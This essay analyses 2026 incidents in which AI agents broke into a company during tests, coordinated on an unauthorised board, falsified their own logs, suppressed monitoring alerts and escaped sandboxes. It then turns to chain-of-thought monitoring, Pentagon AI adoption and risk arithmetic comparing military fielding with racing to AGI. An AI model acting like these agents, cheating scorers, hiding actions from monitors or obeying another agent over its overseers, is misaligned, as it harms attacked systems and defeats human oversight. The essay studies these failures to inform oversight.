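Finding the cause was harder than stopping the agents. OpenAI's investigators concluded that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. That model had also been in training while the first message board existed. A fault in one stage of development reached the next before anyone knew about it, which is a small version of the danger in a research system that trains its own successor.

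The repair is less exact than adding photographs of tractors to a drone program's training data. OpenAI now rewards models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is impossible, and trains them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. The training on unauthorised instructions responds to a case in which an agent paused because its next step would harm a real company's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI also reports that, with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in ordinary use, models can be more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them in a version of the test. The company designed that measurement itself after the attack. The result is good evidence that safeguards restrain the behaviour, but not that they remove the tendency.

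Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

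The escape on 20 September led to a second pause. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

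That exercise gives reason for both optimism and worry. The company found the flaws through deliberate testing and repaired them before resuming. But its agents got out even though it had spent two months strengthening the same defences. It announced the resumption on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, which was too late for outsiders to object. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, there have since been reports that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also late, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the incidents are the reason.

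These pauses are real corrections that delayed OpenAI's work, and the company deserves credit for them, but they are voluntary. OpenAI decides how long they last, whereas regulators independent of Boeing grounded the 737 MAX. Bonta is asking a judge to order changes to OpenAI's testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their models hacked real systems during tests, which partly supports OpenAI's reply but also means the problem extends beyond one company.

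### What the monitors can see

Engineers can read much of a current model's reasoning because the model usually writes it out in words before it acts. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and a second model can search it for signs of trouble. OpenAI already did this for much of its training and for most of its internal coding agents, but not for the tests that led to the attack. Its investigators later ran the monitoring system on the records and say it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

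If that is right, OpenAI could have prevented the worst failure of 2026 with a tool it already had. But it had improved the monitor using what it learned from the attack, which makes the claim less impressive, because a monitor adjusted after a failure should recognise that failure. The agents' intentions were also very easy to see. Some wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised, and when they tried to deceive the scorer, they explained the deception in their reasoning.

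A large group of careless agents is easier to catch than a single one if their chances of being caught are independent. More than 50 agents found the message board within hours of the first message. If a monitor had a 5% chance of flagging each agent, the chance of at least one alarm among 50 would be about 92%. But the agents used the board mainly to share methods, and if they share a method of hiding, the monitor may miss all 50 for the same reason it misses one.

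Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did extensive research on how to change or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records they evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The agents did this because they knew they were in a test and thought the scorer would read the records. They behaved worse and then tampered with the records, whereas earlier worries about models that recognise tests were mostly that they would behave better than usual.

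According to AP's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the repairs. According to the same AP account, OpenAI published research in November that found models harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI had said much the same when it set out its plans to automate research.

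In OpenAI's September exercise, however, its testers did not find a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This is somewhat reassuring, since the testers were trying to find one. But it does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and each new model makes exploiting them easier.

People also need to act on what monitors flag. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Judging 20,000 incidents at half an hour each would take 250 people a 40-hour week. Companies of this size can manage that, but it becomes much harder if incidents increase with the number of agents, which can double far more quickly than a security team.

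### Working safeguards or weak agents

On the hopeful reading, 2026 went roughly as a defender of gradual development would want. The failures came early and did little damage. Investigators traced them to causes that engineers can fix, mainly impossible tasks and missing safeguards. Similarly, in earlier small experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models took far more shortcuts once the approved route was closed. The agents weren't trying to seize anything for its own sake. A number of them refused to take part, and a few sabotaged the theft of private data. Companies paused, and the time OpenAI took to notice an escape fell from eight days to minutes.

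Others accept nearly all of that but draw the opposite lesson, arguing that people recovered control because the agents were clumsy. The agents left tens of thousands of messages in the open, got in each other's way and wrote down their intentions. They spent days attacking a company for information they didn't need, because they had misunderstood how the test was scored. A more capable group with equally bad judgement about what it was allowed to do would make fewer of those mistakes. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, one of the three independent investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

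One observation by OpenAI gives the gloomier reading some support. Without being told to, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This resembles the instrumental convergence that leads some philosophers to expect a superintelligent system to resist correction, though the agents were gathering these things to cheat on a test and did not resist being shut down. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

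The two readings differ little about July and mainly about whether the ability to notice and stop failures will improve faster than the ability to cause them. OpenAI's improvement between July and September is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and in September the whole company was on alert after the worst incident in its history. The later escape was also a different kind of event, in which one model reached one chatbot.

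On balance, the record suggests that people could still correct frontier models in 2026, though sometimes after much too long a delay. It gives no good reason to assume that this will be true of models two generations later. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already better than most people at breaking into computers, so the failure stayed small largely because of what they were trying to do, which is an uncomfortable thing for a safety case to rely on.

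### Evidence that would tell them apart

The most useful figure would be the time between the start of each failure and when somebody stopped it, compared across generations of models. If that time keeps falling as models improve, it would suggest that failures are still being caught and corrected, while a rising time, or finding that the worst incidents went unnoticed for months, would suggest the opposite. Companies would have to publish the dates of even minor incidents. In September OpenAI adopted a framework that favours disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", which would help if the company follows it.

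It also matters who finds the failures. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did, and outside researchers have uncovered others. If developers' own monitors found a growing share of cases, that would suggest the monitors work. But the share could also grow because outsiders stopped looking, so it needs to be paired with tests in which engineers plant misbehaving agents without telling the people on duty. These tests need many trials, because a monitor that misses 5% of cases still has about a 5% chance of catching 59 out of 59. Repeating the same tests with each new model would show whether the monitors are falling behind.

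In July, the agents' written reasoning revealed what they were doing. The clearest warning would be an incident in which a later review found harmful actions but nothing suspicious in the reasoning before them. Monitoring that reasoning, the method OpenAI now relies on most, would then have lost much of its value, however quickly staff respond to its alarms.

Researchers could also test the explanation for July. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A better test would be to retrain a model with part of the data removed. OpenAI suspects that its agents learned to communicate without permission because it had trained models to work in teams. If a model trained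 without the teamwork data never builds a message board, engineers will know the cause and can design around it. If it still builds one, the behaviour has a more general cause, and removing the impossible tasks from one test won't be enough.

OpenAI has agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine its models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. This is much more access than outsiders had in July, but they may still not see what an investigator would most want to see, such as a run that nobody thought to include in the agreement.

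## Whether the two strategies can be kept apart

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all supplied the Pentagon with general-purpose models. The American armed forces therefore no longer fit the comparison between adoption and racing, which assumes that armed forces field narrow systems, such as the drone's vehicle-recognition program, while laboratories build general ones. A government can still field AI without racing to AGI, but it takes on some of the same risks if its systems come directly from the companies leading the race. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, broke into other organisations during tests in 2026.

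### The Pentagon's January strategy

Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy, a memorandum, on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wants an "AI-first" force and measures progress largely by how fast the department adopts AI. The unclassified text doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, so in that respect the strategy puts adoption first, but Hegseth wants people to adopt frontier models.

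| Deadline | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Each service, command and agency names at least three projects to follow seven "pace-setting" ones |
| 90 days | Officials set benchmarks for the objectivity of models, to use in choosing suppliers |
| 180 days | Contracts for AI services include a standard clause allowing "any lawful use" |
| Six months | The seven projects give their first demonstrations to users |
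| 30 days after each public release | Suppliers can get their newest models to the forces |

One of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, aims to give all three million staff access to America's leading models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

Hegseth writes that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. He may mean agreement among parts of the bureaucracy, since his next sentence is about the speed of deployment, or he may mean AI that does what its users intend. He favours less caution under either reading, but only under the second would he be knowingly accepting misaligned systems. He also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers",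 and he creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

The 30-day target leaves little time for the testing and limited fielding that help people correct a narrow system. Suppose a new model has a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks, and testers give it 100 realistic tasks a day for 30 days. They would have about a 26% chance of seeing the fault. If two million people then each gave the model five tasks a week, the fault would appear about 1,000 times a week.

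### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. According to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the Pentagon cleared that version for sensitive but unclassified material. That is well short of Hegseth's goal of AI at all classification levels.

The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has nonetheless spread quickly. It grew from 80,000 to 1.5 million users in its first six months (The Next Web, *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). It had 1.7 million users by the end of August, when ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it (Fortune, 2026), and more than 2 million in one week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

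Most people use it for administrative work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said staff may not bring him a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another said that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil didn't let him build agents or use it in his inbox. Starting with administrative work is fairly safe, but it can still affect operations, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed.

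### Claude in operations

Frontier models also run on classified networks. Anthropic's Claude was the first, in 2024, and it became part of Maven, the Palantir platform that Central Command used to prepare targets in Iran. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* relays a BBC report based largely on unnamed officials and contractors. They said staff fed data from satellite and drone pictures into Claude and other models to identify possible targets. Officials also often used the technology to write one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, adds that American forces reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

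Claude, a general model of the kind that laboratories are racing to improve, was already helping to choose targets by 2026. Staff could also use it to write a brief or search intelligence files without anyone designing, testing or approving a separate program for each task.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company then wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Talks failed, and on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. In March he formally declared the company a supply chain risk,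 a label that officials normally apply to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

The two sides still describe the limits differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions would be much broader than the two Anthropic names. An agent that ran part of a kill chain could fit either side's description of the limits, which may explain some of the disagreement.

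Hegseth had based the designation on two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under one of them and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public views. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other.

The majority's reasons bear on the difference between narrow and general systems. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. The judges still found it enough that Anthropic had trained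 the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The firm adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Eight days later the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in November the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now the ban stands, and the Pentagon has contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

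The ban also gives a rough measure of how quickly the Pentagon can remove a model. The announcement came 220 days after the order of 27 February. Lauren Kahn, who wrote the case for adoption with Michael Horowitz, told the BBC that the delay showed such models "are not just plug and play". An emergency removal would presumably be faster, since the ban was not a response to a dangerous fault and many users wanted to keep Claude. But Michael had told reporters in September that the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, while the BBC's sources said late that month that staff still used Claude widely. If officials disagree about where a model is running, they will struggle to shut it off quickly.

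### Frontier failures in the chain of command

A general model may write briefs, search intelligence and help draw up target lists, so a fault in its training could affect all three tasks.

The court case concerned a model that refuses when its users want it to act. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went ahead when they should have stopped. A customer who demands fewer refusals may also get a model that is less likely to stop when it should, but engineers would have to test the military versions to find out.

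The Army is now giving agents work in the same field, cyber operations. Since April, a task force at Army Cyber Command has trained agents to help secure, defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a person still checks all their work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. Each agent starts with the same limited permissions as a new human operator, and Eubank said that none had strayed. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes him asking how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

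Fielding the agents in small steps is sensible and resembles the drone program's correction loop. But agents that behave well under daily supervision may not do so without it, and the Army's agents may not yet have been given the kind of impossible task that led OpenAI's agents to start hacking.

### Money and demand

Military spending could finance frontier development, but the sums look small. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, while its sale of shares in November raised $81.3 billion, more than 400 times as much. The sale came after the Pentagon had banned the company, so military money was not essential to its progress. However, Anthropic estimates that the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

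Private money mostly supports military AI, rather than the reverse. In his strategy, Hegseth plans to use the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into AI. Military work could slightly slow frontier research, because adapting a model for classified networks and running it for soldiers takes engineers and chips away from developing the next one.

Military demand probably affects the pace of the race more than its funding. The 30-day rule is a main criterion for choosing suppliers, and Michael told Vincent that he wants several models because the leader changes every month. A company that paused for safety could therefore lose military business to one that didn't. Dependence on frontier models also gives the Pentagon a reason to oppose a general slowdown. Graham reports that its chief AI officer has called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. A government that adopts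 AI this way may end up supporting the race without deciding to build AGI.

### More to seize

A misaligned system that tried to use weapons would have to get onto a military network, obtain the authority to give orders, and find weapons that would carry them out without a person nearby. Adoption makes each step easier. Agents already work on Army networks, Agent Network would have them help manage battles, and autonomous weapons need fewer people. Hegseth ordered the department to make its data easier to share and to buy systems with open connections, which would also help an intruder.

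If the system had a 1% chance of succeeding at each step, it would succeed at all three about once in a million attempts. If the Pentagon had already put it on the network, and its chance of gaining authority rose to 10%, it would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how fielding a general model can remove or weaken barriers that together would make success much less likely.

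No known incident has come close to this, and military networks are harder to enter than the one that OpenAI's agents escaped from. The link also matters less for a superintelligence, which might persuade people to act for it or build its own weapons. It matters most for a misaligned system that is too weak to do either but able to misuse weapons that people have already connected.

The number of such weapons may soon grow. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, the Pentagon set out plans in December to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, though congressional support for the command appears weak.

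### Keeping fielded systems narrow

Defenders of adoption can reply that an army need not connect a chatbot to a missile. Strict limits could keep the systems that affect weapons narrow, even if office staff use general models. Several people have proposed such limits, including Senator Mark Kelly, who added a provision to the Senate's defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

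| Limit | Who proposes something like it | Likely cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Model type: no general models in weapons or targeting | Aguirre, who would forbid AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent | Small for drone guidance, large for analysing intelligence |
| Connection: no direct path from a general model to a weapon | Kimball, with his "firebreaks", and Gruetzemacher, with hardware that demands authorisation | Slower transfer of information, since people have to pass it on |
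| Authority: a person decides on each use of force | Kelly, and Anthropic in its refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons | Slower decisions, and weapons that fail when jamming cuts the link |

How much a military would lose by giving up general models varies greatly by task. Ukrainian drones gained much of their accuracy from modest software, so a ban on general models would affect their pilots little. The loss would be greater in staff work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that an agent cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, although that figure comes from the leader of the team that built the agent.

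Human approval takes the most labour in cyber defence. If an army faces 1,000 automated attacks an hour and a person needs two minutes to approve each response, it needs about 33 people on duty. This is why the Army is seeking agents that respond without waiting for an operator. A compromise would let software block suspicious traffic on the Army's own network but require approval for any action outside it.

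These limits would do more to protect weapons from a runaway system than to keep a model's mistakes out of the chain of command. The chatbot in the Chinese ship case was not connected to any weapon. Preventing such errors requires either the disclosure Shanahan proposes, along with checks on the original sources, or a ban on general models in intelligence work, which would slow that work.

A limit also has to survive pressure to remove it. The Barrier Removal Board can waive the Pentagon's own rules, and after the appeals court's ruling a supplier that insists on restrictions risks exclusion. Seventeen former officials argue in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* that the precedent could discourage AI companies from setting safeguards at all. Michael's side has some force, since a commander can't plan operations that a company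 might veto, and voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But if suppliers can't set limits, Congress has to set them.

Congress has made slow progress. The House narrowly passed its defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version to protest the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiators were still working on a final text in late November. The article also says the administration has denied that Congress has the authority to limit its power, or has refused to follow recent provisions. A legal limit might therefore hold only if Congress were willing to withhold money from a Pentagon that ignored it.

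## Which risk is larger under which assumptions

Even if Congress kept general models away from weapons, governments would still have to decide which danger deserves more caution. A mistake by fielded AI could start a nuclear war, and a race to AGI could produce a system nobody can correct. Nobody has measured the probability of either, but simple arithmetic can show which guesses the answer depends on and how wrong they would have to be to change it.

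### A comparison with invented numbers

Two formulas describe the risks over the same period, say ten years:

fielding risk = *w* × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*)

racing risk = *a* × *m*

In the fielding formula, *n* is the number of military AI failures that involve a nuclear-armed rival, like the false report about the Chinese ship, and *q* is the chance that any one of them leads to nuclear war. The chance that none does is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one war. The weight *w* compares the harm of that war with the harm of permanently losing control over AI, and equals 1 if the two are equally bad. In the racing formula, *a* is the chance that the race yields a system able to escape control, and *m* is how much racing adds to the chance that control of that system fails.

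All the numbers here are invented. Suppose fielded military AI fails 20 times, a nuclear war is half as bad as permanently losing control of AI (*w* = 0.5), and the race has a 30% chance of producing AGI (*a* = 0.3). If one failure in 2,000 leads to war, the chance of war is about 1%, and the fielding risk is half of that, or 0.5%. If one failure in 200 leads to war, the chance of war is 9.5% and the fielding risk is 4.8%. The racing risk is 0.3% if racing adds one percentage point to the chance of losing control if AGI is built, and 6% if it adds 20.

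| | Racing adds little danger (*m* = 0.01) | Racing adds a lot (*m* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures rarely lead to war (*q* = 0.0005) | Fielding 0.5%, racing 0.3% | Fielding 0.5%, racing 6% |
| Failures lead to war more often (*q* = 0.005) | Fielding 4.8%, racing 0.3% | Fielding 4.8%, racing 6% |

When only one of the two dangers is high, one risk is much larger than the other. Racing is 12 times as dangerous as fielding in the top right cell, and fielding is 16 times as dangerous as racing in the bottom left. The two risks are similar in size in the other two cells. Raising the weight given to a nuclear war from 0.5 to 0.65 would make fielding the larger risk in the bottom right.

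If *m* is 0.05, between these extremes, the racing risk is 1.5%. The fielding risk is the same when the chance of at least one war is 3%, which happens when *q* is about 0.0015, meaning one failure in 660 leads to war. If failures lead to war more often than that, fielding is the larger risk.

For small values of *q*, the break-even point is roughly *a* × *m* divided by *w* × *n*, so misjudging the number of failures matters as much as misjudging how dangerous each one is. With one failure a month for ten years instead of 20 in all, the break-even point falls to one in 3,900. Outsiders can't count the failures because few become public.

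A planner who can't choose between the high and low values should average the risks they produce instead of picking a value in between. If both values of *q* are equally likely, the average fielding risk is 2.6%, and if both values of *m* are equally likely, the average racing risk is 3.2%. These averages are close, and the high values account for nearly all of each. Dismissing either risk therefore requires ruling out its high value, not just showing that the low value is plausible.

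### How likely one failure is to start a war

Experts disagree about *q* by far more than the tenfold gap in the table. The closest evidence comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). The Washington think tank held three workshops in 2024, where 36 nuclear specialists, country specialists and skilled forecasters judged hypothetical crises set in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and set the United States against China, Russia or North Korea. Participants estimated the chance of escalation through five steps: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on an American state.

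Participants' estimates of the chance that one of the Chinese crises would reach the top step, all-out nuclear war, differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, war would break out after about 11 seconds by one participant's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. The first estimate amounts to a *q* of about 9%, which would put the fielding risk at 43%. The second would put it at practically zero.

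Much of this gap comes from multiplying small numbers. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance concludes that one such crisis in 100,000 ends in all-out war, while someone who gives each step a 1% chance concludes that one in 10 billion does. Both would call every step unlikely, so a minister listening to them might not notice that their estimates differ by a factor of 100,000. In the workshops, participants' fields of expertise were also unrelated to how likely they thought escalation was.

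The workshops are an imperfect guide to AI failures, which may start lower on the ladder. For example, nobody died because of the false report about the Chinese ship. On the other hand, the formula's *q* should be higher than an estimate for all-out war alone, because it also covers limited nuclear wars.

History doesn't narrow the range much either. Some forecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute listed past near misses, such as false alarms and the Cuban missile crisis, and guessed the chance that each would have ended in war. The institute reports that the forecasters found this very subjective, because people disagree about what counts as a near miss and how close each one came, and some near misses may still be secret. The fielding formula is subjective in the same way.

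By a common rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *N* attempts, its chance per attempt is probably below 3/*N*. If there have been 20 near misses without a nuclear war, the rule gives an upper bound of 15% for *q*, which is 100 times the break-even value of one in 660. Showing that *q* is below the break-even value would take about 2,000 near misses without a war, and gathering that evidence would be too dangerous.

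Very small risk estimates deserve particular suspicion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an engineer calculates that a military AI failure has a one in a million chance of leading to war, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong and the true figure is one in 200. The overall chance is then about one in 20,000, or 50 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. The same caution applies to any calculation that a new training method makes loss of control nearly impossible.

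### How bad a nuclear war would be

Someone who counts only outcomes from which humanity never recovers will give nuclear war little weight. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) says that nuclear war is clearly a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one, though it also calls the consequences highly uncertain. Nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the climate and ruins harvests, could kill more people than the explosions, and scientists disagree about how severe it would be.

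The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how much lower the weight might be. Its 169 participants included specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The forecasts below run to 2100. A catastrophe means more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and extinction includes any fall in population below 5,000. The AI figures come from *The Economist*, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*.

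| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Specialists in each field |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction through nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Dividing the median chance of nuclear extinction by the median chance of nuclear catastrophe gives about 2% for the superforecasters and 7% for the nuclear specialists, of whom there were only 13. This ratio of medians is crude. It also leaves out a collapse that people survive but never recover from, so a weight based on it should be somewhat higher, though probably still far below 0.5.

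When the weight *w* is 0.07 and the racing risk is 1.5%, fielding is the larger risk only if more than 1.2% of failures lead to war, about eight times the earlier break-even. When *w* is 0.02, the threshold rises to 6.7%. The fielding risk can never exceed *w*, so if *w* is 0.02 and racing carries a risk of 6%, no value of *q* can make fielding the larger risk.

Someone who thinks a war that killed hundreds of millions of people is as bad as permanently losing control would instead set *w* at 1, which would lower the break-even to one failure in 1,300. The weight is partly a moral choice, so no forecast can settle it.

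The superforecasters' answers support either ranking, depending on whether we compare the risk of catastrophe or of extinction. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction through AI was about five times as likely as extinction through nuclear weapons.

A nuclear war could also stop before it becomes all-out. In about two-thirds of the cases in the Carnegie workshops, participants' estimates implied that once a war went nuclear, nuclear use would most likely stay within the region and would be least likely to reach a US state. If those estimates are right, the average nuclear war would deserve less weight than an all-out one.

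### Racers also have armies

A country that races still fields AI, so its total risk is the fielding risk plus the racing risk, although the two formulas treat fielding and racing as alternatives. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up military AI as well. If that doubled the number of failures from 20 to 40, the fielding risk alone would rise from 1.5% to 2.9% with *q* at 0.0015.

This weakens an objection that the table seems to support. A high chance that ordinary military AI starts a nuclear war is a reason to field it slowly, or to keep it away from anything that touches a rival's nuclear forces, but it isn't a reason to race, because racing doesn't remove that danger. Even in the bottom left cell, where fielding is 16 times as dangerous as racing, a government that raced would face both risks.

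The racing formula also assumes that a system able to escape control is equally likely whether or not anyone races. If racing brings such a system sooner, the formula understates the risk that racing adds. Suppose a race gives a 30% chance of building the system within ten years and a 15% chance of then losing control of it, while slower development gives 20% and 10%. The overall risks are 4.5% and 2%, so racing adds 2.5 percentage points. The formula gives only 1.5, because it applies the five-point difference in control to a 30% chance of the system in both cases. Slower development only postpones some of the extra risk, since the slower country may build the system in year 12.

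The case for racing has to rest on the harm of losing the race. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of racing if the first country holds back. Let *d* be the expected harm from a rival that races unopposed, which is the chance that it gains lasting dominance, for example through permanent authoritarian rule, multiplied by how bad that would be on the same scale as *w*. Racing against the rival halves this harm. Any race, by one country or two, carries the 1.5% loss-of-control risk. The table leaves out the fielding risk because it is the same in both columns.

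| | Hold back | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.5 × 1.5% = 0.75% | 1.5% |
| Rival's dominance | 0.5 × *d* | 0.5 × *d*/2 = 0.25 × *d* |

On these figures, racing is the better choice if *d* is above 3%. But the table assumes that the rival's decision doesn't depend on what the first country does, and most of the disagreement between advocates and opponents of racing is about this assumption. If seeing the first country race raises the rival's chance of racing from 50% to 90%, the harm from the rival's dominance in the "Race" column becomes 0.45 × *d*, and racing is better only if *d* is above 15%.

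The case for racing is strongest when a rival is certain to race regardless of what others do. If two racers are no more dangerous than one, loss of control is equally likely whether or not a second racer joins, so joining is better for any positive *d*. If a second racer raises the risk from 1.5% to 3%, joining is better only when *d* is above 3%. The race model described earlier, in which a close competitor pushes a leader to cut its precautions, suggests that two racers usually are more dangerous than one.

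People who fear a rival's victory can set *d* very high. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. If *d* were 40%, the rival were certain to race, and racing halved *d*, racing would look worthwhile even if it added almost 20 percentage points to the chance of losing control. An official who reasons this way should also ask how likely racing is to prevent the rival's victory, because the halving is an assumption.

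### The value of waiting

Both formulas describe a single decision, but a government that holds back this year can still race next year, whereas it can't undo a permanent loss of control over an AI system. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed this kind of choice in 1974. Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing natural areas. A government that leaves a valley wild can still build a dam there later, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. If better information is on the way, keeping the choice open has value in itself, which economists call option value.

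Suppose that racing now has a 95% chance of a gain of 10 and a 5% chance of a loss of 100. Its expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so a government that considers only expected value would race.

Waiting reduces the value of success to 8. But suppose that by then researchers know whether the system would escape control. In the 95% of cases where the system is safe, the government goes ahead and gains 8. In the other 5%, it stops and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, or 3.1 more than racing at once. Waiting reduces the average gain from success by 1.9 but avoids an average loss of 5.

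With these payoffs, waiting is better whenever the chance of disaster is above about 2%. Below that, a government does better to race immediately, even if waiting would resolve all its uncertainty. Someone who thinks misalignment is very unlikely can therefore accept the theory of option value and still favour racing.

The option-value argument for pausing AGI applies less often to weapons. A military can ground a faulty drone program, so it can learn by fielding a few drones and gains little by waiting. But it can't undo a war started by software that hunts for nuclear launchers. Pausing that use of AI would have option value for the same reason as pausing AGI, and a country would give up much less by doing so.

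### When waiting fails

In this example, waiting is better only if the government learns something in the meantime. If it knows no more at the end, it faces the same 5% chance of losing 100 for a smaller gain. The expected value is then 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 100 = 2.6, which is less than the 4.5 it could have had at the start.

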